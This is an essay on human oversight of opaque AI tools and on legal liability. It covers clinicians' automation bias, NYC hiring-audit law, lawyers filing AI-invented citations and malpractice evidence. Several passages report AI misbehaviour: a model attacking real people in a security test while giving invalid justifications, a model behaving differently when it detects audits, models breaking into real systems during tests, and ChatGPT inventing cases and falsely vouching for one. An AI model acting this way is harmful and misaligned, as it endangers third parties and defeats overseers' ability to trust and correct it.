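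The experimenters invented the product and its mistakes, and a real tool that was wrong 30% of the time would probably lose its users' trust quickly. But people have less reason to check a tool that is rarely wrong, so they might catch an even smaller share of its errors.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct advice helped them greatly, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. The paper adds that people defer more when an output is harder to check independently, which suggests that supervisors are less likely to catch the errors of an opaque system.

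Doctors also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those without, and the difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. A hospital that tells staff to be more sceptical could therefore lose some of the tool's benefit.

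Supervisors do not always defer to an AI system. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients that looked for traces of a chatbot's assessments in doctors' notes. A classifier could hardly distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from those written without it, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot wholesale. It is weaker evidence about whether they would have caught an error, because doctors who ignored the chatbot would have written the same notes.

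The people who gain most from AI advice are those who know least about the problem, so they are probably the worst placed to notice a mistake. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's lists of possible diagnoses made less-experienced physicians significantly more accurate but did not help specialists, and much of the gain disappeared when the model's answers were biased. Training may help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more when they also learn about AI, although its own simulation found signs of overreliance.

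### Whether explanations help

An obvious remedy is to have the system give reasons for its answers. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this on 101 American radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from short descriptions and scans. One group had no AI, and the other three saw output from GPT-4, an older model. Of these three, one group saw only a diagnosis, one saw five possible diagnoses with short reasons, and one saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

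The radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis. Neither of the other two formats significantly improved accuracy compared with having no AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors.

Their figures on wrong diagnoses support that conclusion only weakly. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong answer 30% of the time, a figure based on only four cases. Those who saw only the diagnosis did so 25% to 31% of the time, so the reasoning hardly changed how often people followed a mistake. Part of the gain probably came from the model, which was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it did not.

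Radiologists did worst with the list of possible diagnoses. When its top suggestion was wrong, they gave it as their answer 63% to 80% of the time. Doctors are used to weighing candidate diagnoses, and a list may give them the impression that someone has already done so.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. In the study of blood diseases, extra reasoning text did not undo the harm from biased answers.

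A language model's stated reasons can also be unreliable. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a security test in which an Anthropic model tried to attack real people outside the test. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. In some situations it attacked even though, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. The researchers warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. A nurse supervising an AI system would be worse off relying on such an explanation than having none.

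Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether medical AI needs to be explainable. They argue that doctors can judge a closed tool much as they judge a treatment trial, by looking at how its makers tested it and on whom. Critics reply that test results transfer less well for AI than for drugs, and sometimes don't hold even at another hospital in the same city. Blackman and Veerapen attribute this to faults in the model and its training data. They argue that open documentation would reveal such faults, whereas an explanation can be plausible even when the answer is wrong.

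That answer is convincing for the ward tool's weakness on surgical patients, which the vendor's documents could have disclosed. It is less convincing when the error is in one patient's data. If a display showed that the score relied on a blood pressure reading from six hours ago, the nurse could take a new one.

### When there is nothing to check

People in these experiments were shown advice and knew their task was to judge it. The nurse in the example had only the absence of an alert. At the hospital's threshold, the system is wrong in nine of every 977 cases without an alert, or fewer than 1%, and nothing on the screen distinguishes those nine from the rest.

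Htin describes two reasons people do badly at this kind of task. One is automation bias, and the other is "vigilance decrement", the decline in attention during passive monitoring. Htin's example is Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021. The system that controls engine thrust malfunctioned, and the pilots did not check the engine instruments for several minutes. By the time the autopilot disengaged, they could not recover.

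One response, which Htin recommends, is to add "friction", meaning steps that deliberately slow a decision down. For example, software could require a judge to enter her reasons for a sentence before it shows her a risk score, then ask her to reconcile the two if they differ. On the ward, a nurse could record whether a patient looks or feels unwell before she sees his score. In the example, the nurse would then have seen the patient's complaint beside the low score and been asked to explain the difference. At one minute per patient and four rounds a shift, a nurse with eight patients would spend 32 minutes on this, so the hospital might limit it to wards where the tool was weak.

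### The moral crumple zone

When a machine and its supervisor fail together, people tend to blame the supervisor. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called the supervisor's position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because supervisors absorb the blame for failures of systems they only partly controlled.

Htin's main example is the 2018 death of a pedestrian in Arizona, who was hit by a self-driving Uber test car that had failed to classify her correctly. Uber settled with her family. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. Htin also describes social workers who use software to predict risks to children. If they override it and a child is hurt, people blame them for ignoring the data, but if they follow it and it discriminates, people blame them for that too.

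The nurse's case is a better example than the Arizona case. She had seven other patients, and her employer had chosen both the threshold and the staffing. Attention does fade during passive monitoring, but the Arizona driver chose to watch a show and could have looked at the road, as could the driver found 67% at fault in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

Under respondeat superior, the hospital normally pays for the nurse's carelessness in such a case, but the doctrine does not protect her from discipline, the loss of her licence or guilt. The vendor also benefits, because it does not bear any share of fault that a jury assigns to the nurse. A hospital that records the cause as "nurse error" is likely to retrain the nurse and leave the threshold unchanged.

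### A different standard for oversight

The AI Act requires deployers to ensure that overseers have competence, training and authority, but not to show that overseers catch errors. Htin argues that such laws require a person to be present without ensuring that she can intervene. If a tool detects tumours from patterns invisible to the human eye, a clinician cannot verify its output by looking, and the burden of checking, B in the Hand formula, "effectively approaches infinity".

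A clinician can check an opaque system's output by ordering another test or a biopsy, or by examining the patient on the ward. The hospital could not afford these checks for every output, so it has to decide which ones need them.

Htin proposes three duties. Deployers would have to design the work around what people can actually do, including training them on how the tool fails. Developers would have to show that their systems are robust, and a court would presume the developer negligent after an unexplained harm unless it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Both would have to monitor the tool in use and report failures to a central database.

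The presumption would help a patient who cannot find out why his score was low. But a developer could rebut it with documents showing that it followed every step of a standard, which would reward the defensive paperwork that liability is supposed to discourage. Htin would also treat the use of a closed system in high-stakes work as a breach unless the system showed its uncertainty and the data it relied on. But explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong answers, so a hospital could install such displays without making anyone safer.

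A better standard might be based on how many errors the staff catch. The hospital could run drills with simulated patients who have low scores but visible signs of decline, and count how many the nurses examine. If they examined 14 of 20, the estimated catch rate would be 70%, though with so few drills the true rate could be between 46% and 88%. Nurses who know they are in a drill will probably be more careful than usual, and a hospital could make the drills too easy. Even so, a court could learn more from a measured catch rate than from a training register.

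### What access to the model would add

Developers can examine their own models much more closely than a hospital can. They can read a model's reasoning text, its actions and its internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while working. UK AISI concluded in a May report, drawing on 25 expert interviews, that such methods largely work for today's systems but depend on properties that are likely to erode.

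Access to a model's internals can reveal things that its outputs do not show. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic examined its model Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from audits of the model. In 43% of them, the internal readings indicated that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result, which is harder to work out than whether the internal state was present.

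Full access also does not ensure that anyone looks in the right place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, and found three. The scan had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case, and Anthropic discovered them only while assembling material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

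A hospital with the same access could do much less with it. The table shows what the hospital in the example would probably learn from different kinds of access.

| What the hospital gets | Is the tool weak on surgical patients? | Does it have a one-in-10,000 failure? | Why was this patient's score low? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs on its own patients | Yes, after a few months | No, too few patients | No |
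| The vendor's test results and failure reports | Yes, if the vendor looked | Perhaps | No |
| The right to run the tool on any records it likes | Yes, within days | Perhaps, with enough records | Partly, by changing one input at a time |
| A simple model's full design | Yes | Perhaps, by reading the formula | Usually |
| A large neural network's weights | Yes, by running it | Perhaps, with specialist tools | Uncertain |

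Much of the benefit comes from the third row. With 30,000 past records, the hospital could run a test in an afternoon that would take 20 months on live patients. It would have to leave out records the vendor had used in training, since a model usually does better on cases it was trained on. The vendor could allow this test without revealing anything about the model's design.

Seeing the design would help most with a simple model. If the formula treats a missing blood pressure reading as normal, a statistician who read it would notice at once, while a tester would have to think of trying records without the reading. To examine a large neural network, the hospital would need researchers and tools that few organisations outside the leading developers have, and even those researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output. Access to the model's internals would therefore do little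 for most hospitals directly, though it could be valuable to someone examining the tool for them.

### Inspectors who work for many hospitals

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which outside experts with privileged access assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Competing firms will therefore sometimes give the same examiner such access.

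In October 2026, three METR researchers reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk report that deals with misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal report, and the researchers did not examine the models. They call their review relatively lightweight, and they had less access than Anthropic described in a later announcement about independent evaluators. Reviewers who see only a company's report can test its reasoning, but they can hardly find a problem that the company missed or left out.

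Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). Even with this wider access, METR still thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that such reviews are hard because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and because companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could verify. Hospital tools would be easier to examine, because an examiner could use hospital records to check the vendor's claim about how many deteriorating patients the tool catches.

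The examiner would also have more cases to study. If 100 hospitals of the same size pooled their results, they would reach 30,000 patients in about six days and see about 15 cases a month of a failure that affects one patient in 10,000. The examiner would still have to recognise what those 15 patients had in common. Access to the model would be most useful at this step, because an expert could test a suspected cause directly. If the work cost $400,000 a year, each hospital would pay $4,000, half the price of the single check on surgical patients that the hospital in the example skipped.

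The terms of the examination would matter as much as the examiner's expertise. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review and to redact any part of it, although it made no redactions. A vendor with such a veto could suppress the finding that hospitals most needed, so the hospitals should hire the examiner themselves and make the vendor's cooperation a condition of the licence. They would also have to agree in advance that the examiner may report a weakness to all of them at once, even if some of their lawyers would prefer no written record of it.

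## Evidence on whether liability brings precautions or paperwork

The calculation in which paperwork cost a hospital less than testing used invented figures, and real organisations may behave differently. The best evidence would compare deployers that face liability with similar ones that don't, measuring how many people their AI systems harm or how often they take precautions known to reduce harm. For example, a researcher could take hospitals that use the same deterioration tool, in states with and without caps on malpractice damages, and count how many in each group tested the tool on their own patients. Counting policies or training certificates would not help, because a hospital that only wanted to look careful would have those too.

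Data on how liability affects the behaviour of AI deployers are scarce. *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (Stroud, Curtis and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 42 American physicians about AI tools for psychiatry, in which physicians raised legal liability as a risk. But interviews about hypothetical tools cannot show whether that worry makes anyone more careful. Most of the evidence therefore comes from related areas, such as hiring software, legal work and ordinary medical malpractice.

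### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor examine it every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law requires deployers to examine software that someone else built, though it is not a liability rule because it does not make employers pay for harm. Several groups have checked the results.

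The auditor must calculate an "impact ratio" for each sex and racial group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance to the next stage, the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer whose software gave women a ratio of 0.3 could comply by publishing that number.

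Five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search for audits and notices from 391 employers, and the students found 18 audits and 13 notices. Many of the roughly 95% of employers with no audit found may have had no duty to publish anything. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gave the software's score 30% of the weight and the interview 35% would be exempt. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

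The published audits are often poor. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers 116 of them, from 31 organisations. In 83%, the auditors lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and 53% reported at least one ratio below 0.8. If all the applicants of unknown race or sex had belonged to the group being examined, a deliberately extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If they had the same mix of race and sex as the other applicants, the figure would be 28%.

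Some audits could not have found bias. The law lets auditors use "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and some of them generated applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores will usually look fair whatever the software does. Auditors can also pool data from several employers, so a company may publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

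### Weak enforcement and a weak rule

The city also enforced the law badly. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), when the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

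Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI Consulting sells these bias audits, add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one test caller to complain to the employer. The department mostly waited for complaints, although the law allows it to look for violations without them. Few came, which is unsurprising because applicants can hardly know how much weight an employer gave to a score. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations beyond complaints.

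Perfect enforcement would have produced more and better audits, but employers could still have avoided the law by giving the software slightly less weight, or published a bad ratio and changed nothing. The law would have affected hiring only if the published ratios embarrassed employers into changing or rejected applicants used them in court.

The possibility of lawsuits also gives employers a reason not to publish audits. Wright and colleagues calculate that an employer could owe at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation (365 days at $1,500), while a discrimination case can cost much more. Some employers may therefore prefer the fine to publishing evidence against themselves. Arlen and Kraakman predicted this in their model, in which firms avoid monitoring because it exposes them to liability. A better rule would count a missing audit against the employer in a discrimination case.

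Enforcement has probably become stronger since then. Sam Levine, who formerly ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (April 2026) describes campaigns on hidden fees, subscriptions and delivery workers' pay, but does not mention the audit law. By October Levine had set out an AI strategy that stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. In November WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported that the department had more money, more staff and a new research division, and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. These changes did not add a minimum ratio to the law.

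### Lawyers who file invented cases

Court penalties for lawyers who cite cases invented by AI are a closer test of liability, because a professional relies on an opaque system and is personally responsible for its errors. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes.

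A lawyer can catch a citation to a nonexistent case without inspecting the model, by looking it up in a legal database, which takes a minute or two. The opposing lawyer has good reason to check too, and the judge can see the false citation itself, not just a record of the first lawyer's diligence. If liability ever makes people supervise opaque systems carefully, it should do so for false citations.

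Yet the number of cases keeps growing. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a worldwide database of court decisions about invented material, which passed 500 decisions in November 2025 and 1,200 by April 2026. Penalties have also grown. A federal court in Oregon ordered one lawyer to pay about $110,000 in fines and costs. Some lawyers carry on after a warning. In February 2026 a New York judge, Katherine Polk Failla, entered a default judgment against a client whose lawyer had repeatedly filed false citations in the same case.

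These figures do not prove that penalties have failed, because lawyers' use of AI has grown quickly too. In the American Bar Association's surveys, the share of lawyers using it rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024. If 10 of 1,000 lawyers who used AI to write briefs filed invented cases in one year, and 150 of 30,000 did so two years later, the count would have risen fifteenfold while the rate fell by half. Judges and opponents also look harder for false citations than they did in 2023. Many of the filers represent themselves and have no licence to lose. American courts receive tens of millions of cases a year, so the known incidents are a tiny share. Testing whether penalties work would require the number of filings written with AI, which nobody records.

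The penalties have not stopped lawyers from filing briefs with unchecked citations. One reason may be that checking costs more than the expected fine. Checking 30 citations at two minutes each takes an hour, which might cost $300. If an unchecked brief has a 1% chance of leading to a penalty, a $5,000 fine has an expected cost of only $50. The fine alone would have to exceed $30,000 to make checking worthwhile, although the risk to a lawyer's reputation adds to the incentive.

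Probably few of these lawyers made that calculation. Many have told judges that they did not know the tool could invent cases, or that they trusted a colleague to have checked. A penalty does little to deter someone who doesn't believe there is a risk. Wider publicity should make lawyers more aware of the risk over time.

Firms have responded partly with paperwork. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), lawyers from Morgan & Morgan, a large American firm, submitted a filing in which eight of the nine cited cases did not exist. The judge fined three lawyers between $1,000 and $3,000 each. The firm added a box to its AI platform that lawyers must tick to acknowledge that the output may be wrong. This creates evidence that they knew of the danger, but they can tick the box without checking any citations.

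Records can also protect a firm when its staff are careless. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, disqualified three lawyers from a case over invented citations, observing that fines and embarrassment had evidently not deterred others. She did not penalise their firm, Butler Snow, whose policies already restricted the use of AI for research. That may well have been fair, since the lawyers had ignored a real policy, but it also gives other firms a reason to have a written policy whether or not anyone follows it.

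### Defensive medicine

There is much more data on malpractice law, because doctors have faced lawsuits for generations. The usual complaint is that it leads to *defensive medicine*, tests and treatments that doctors order to lower their legal risk rather than because the patient needs them. Unlike defensive paperwork, defensive medicine gives patients extra care, and the economic question is whether that care makes them any safer.

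*Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) uses an unusually good comparison from the American military's health system. During the study period, service members treated in military hospitals could not sue for negligent care, but their relatives could.

| Patient | Treated in a military hospital | Treated in a civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Service member | Cannot sue | Can sue |
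| Relative of a service member | Can sue | Can sue |

Comparing service members directly with their relatives would be misleading, because many of the relatives are older and less fit. So Frakes and Gruber also used the closure of hospitals on military bases, which pushed both groups into civilian care. Relatives could sue in either setting, but service members could sue only in civilian care. If spending rose by 12% for service members and 7% for relatives, for example, the extra five percentage points would be an estimate of the effect of liability.

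*Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) found suggestive evidence that immunity from malpractice suits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) found that, for elderly Americans with heart disease, state reforms that directly reduced doctors' liability lowered hospital spending by 5% to 9%, without substantial effects on deaths or complications.

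These results count against the idea that more liability always means more safety. But the military comparison is limited, because doctors there still answer to their superiors and can lose their licences. Service members' relatives who are injured in a military hospital sue the government, not the doctor, so the threat to the doctor was indirect. Broad measures such as death rates can also miss rare injuries.

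A hospital that feared lawsuits over a deterioration tool might respond similarly by setting the alert threshold so low that doctors spent their nights examining patients who were not getting worse. Some of that caution would be worthwhile, as the earlier comparison of Epic's two thresholds suggested, but at a threshold well below both, the extra work might outweigh the harm prevented.

### Where liability has improved safety

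Other studies find that liability protects patients. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, Zabinski and Black (2022) used standard indicators of avoidable harm in hospitals to study five American states that capped malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005. Hospital safety in those states gradually worsened after the caps, relative to states that made no such change.

Who pays damages seems to matter as well as how much they pay. In *First Do No Harm?* (2008), Currie and MacLeod studied American births under different state liability reforms. Caps on damages increased caesarean sections and complications, while abolishing joint and several liability reduced both. They argue that when each defendant pays only its own share, a doctor can no longer rely on a rich hospital to pay for her mistakes, so she takes more care. For AI, this suggests that the vendor and the hospital should each bear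 the cost of their own carelessness. The patient could still be protected if the vendor went bankrupt, because a court could make the hospital pay in full and let it recover the vendor's share, provided no contract capped that recovery.

Anaesthesia is probably the most encouraging precedent. Faced with expensive malpractice claims in the 1980s, the American Society of Anesthesiologists began collecting insurers' closed claim files to look for common causes. Many injuries came from breathing problems that nobody had noticed in time. The society adopted monitoring standards in 1986 and later required devices that measure oxygen in the blood. Deaths and insurance premiums fell, though better drugs and training contributed too. The lawsuits helped partly because they produced case files from many hospitals, which no single hospital could have assembled.

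Still, these successes are not typical. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies and found that most showed no association between liability risk and the quality of care. One likely reason is that few injured patients sue, which gives hospitals little financial reason to prevent injuries. A study of New York hospitals in 1984 estimated that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a claim.

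Strict liability avoids part of that problem, and workers' compensation is its best-known large-scale example. American employers pay for injuries at work whether or not they were careless, and large employers' premiums rise with their claims. Moore and Viscusi, in *Compensation Mechanisms for Job Risks* (1990), estimated that workplace deaths would be considerably more common without workers' compensation. But injured workers usually know there is a claim to make, unlike many hospital patients.

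### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

A hospital's incentives also depend on how juries treat doctors who use AI. If jurors punish doctors for overruling an AI system but excuse them for following it, liability will make doctors defer to the system even when their own judgement is better.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults a story about a doctor choosing the dose of a cancer drug. Across versions of the story, an AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants judged the doctor most favourably for accepting advice to give the standard dose. Rejecting advice to give an unusual dose did not give the doctor similar protection.

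These participants did not treat the standard dose as protection from liability once an AI had recommended something else, which weakens the argument that malpractice law leads doctors to use AI only as confirmation. In a real trial, the judge would instruct the jury on the customary standard of care, which might restore some of that protection.

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) examined overruling more directly in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. About 1,300 American adults read that a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The radiologist's mistake was the same in every version of the case, but the AI's part in it varied.

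| What the AI did | Jurors who blamed the radiologist: brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

Jurors were considerably more likely to blame a radiologist who overruled a correct AI. Agreeing with a wrong AI lowered the blame only slightly, and the differences could be due to chance. These figures suggest that jurors reward deference when the AI raises an alarm, but hardly at all when it doesn't.

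Suppose an AI system flags 100 scans, 10 of which show a real bleed, and the radiologist can correctly dismiss nearly all the false alarms by looking at the scans. If she orders another scan for all 100, she is safe from blame, but 90 patients get a needless scan that she does not pay for. If she trusts her own judgement and misses one bleed, she faces a jury that knows the AI was right but will never hear about the false alarms she dismissed correctly.

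In one version of the brain-bleed case, Bernstein and colleagues told participants how often the AI's alarms were false, and the share who blamed the radiologist for disagreeing with it fell from 73% to 49%. The effect was much smaller for lung cancer. A hospital that measured its tool's false alarms would therefore have better evidence to defend its doctors, which gives it a legal incentive to do real testing. But a drop from 73% to 49% would not by itself make testing cheaper than paperwork in the earlier calculation, which required a larger drop in findings of fault.

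The second row of the table applies to the nurse in the running example. Her tool also gave no alert, and she could expect little protection from that. Hospitals therefore have a reason to tell nurses not to rely on the absence of an alert, but unfortunately a memo saying so would cost less than employing enough nurses to act on it.

These participants read short scenarios and did not deliberate with other jurors, which is also a weakness of the mock-juror study of blame shifting. The patient was harmed in every version, which is appropriate because patients rarely sue unless they are harmed.

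### What firms do after an incident

Another source of evidence is what organisations did after their AI systems caused harm. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of such events. The database's editors had tagged responses to 48 of the incidents, in 163 reports. Only five of those reports were official statements from a developer or deployer. The companies said they intended to improve, but none explained what it had learned or would do differently.

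Most of the other responses came from victims, campaigners and politicians, or were remarks that journalists or regulators had obtained from the companies. Several companies blamed someone else. When researchers found that a sepsis prediction tool made many more errors than advertised, the developer's spokesperson said that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated*, accused of running articles by invented authors, blamed the firm that had supplied the articles. In the group that Richards and colleagues examined, no tagged responses came from businesses that deployed another company's language model.

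Vendors may also respond differently depending on whom they harm. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay caused a scandal by insulting Twitter users, but opened a formal inquiry within a month when one of its AI products harmed an organisation. Richards and colleagues treat this as tentative evidence that organisations get more substantive answers than individuals do. If so, a hospital could probably get a fuller answer from its vendor than a patient could.

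A firm may make changes that a news database doesn't record, and its lawyers may well advise it not to describe a repair while someone might sue. Epic's overhaul of its sepsis model is an example of a change that a search of company statements would miss. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. Outside researchers had published poor results for the old model, and their criticism is a more likely cause of the overhaul than any lawsuit.

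Detroit's police provide the clearest example of change after a lawsuit. Richards and colleagues record that the force changed how it used facial recognition after three false arrests and one successful lawsuit. Under a June 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, one of the men wrongly arrested, officers may not arrest anyone solely because the software produced a match. The city also agreed to review earlier cases in which police had used facial recognition to get arrest warrants. A court can enforce the arrest rule without understanding the software, because it only needs to check what other evidence the officers had.

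### Precautions with visible results

Detroit's rule and citation checks both concern things a court can see for itself. Many of a hospital's precautions are harder to observe, so liability is likely to affect them differently.

| Precaution on the ward | What a court can check | Probable effect of liability |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the alert threshold | The setting and the miss rate that goes with it | A real change, possibly with too many alarms |
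| Testing on surgical patients | The raw results, which an expert can recalculate | Real testing, unless the hospital is safer not knowing |
| Stopping use after complaints | The complaints and the date the tool went off | A real change, if nurses can complain in writing |
| Examining patients who feel unwell | Usually only the instruction to do so | Mostly instructions |
| Training staff about the tool | The attendance register | Mostly registers |

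The entries in the last column are judgements, since nobody has measured them for hospital AI. Malpractice evidence suggests that even the real changes will be modest as long as few patients sue.

A court or an insurer can move a precaution up the table by asking for a result instead of a record, such as the catch rate from drills with simulated patients. New York's audits show why the request should be specific. The city required a number but didn't require data from real applicants or set a minimum. Anyone who relies on a hospital's catch rate therefore needs to choose the simulated cases and set an acceptable rate.

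Visible results also help only if someone looks at them. Opposing lawyers are paid to find false citations, yet some lawyers still risk filing them. When a hospital tool raises no alert for a patient, no opponent is there to check it. A court could easily examine the tool's threshold and test results, but the patient's lawyer would first have to learn that the ward was using a tool.
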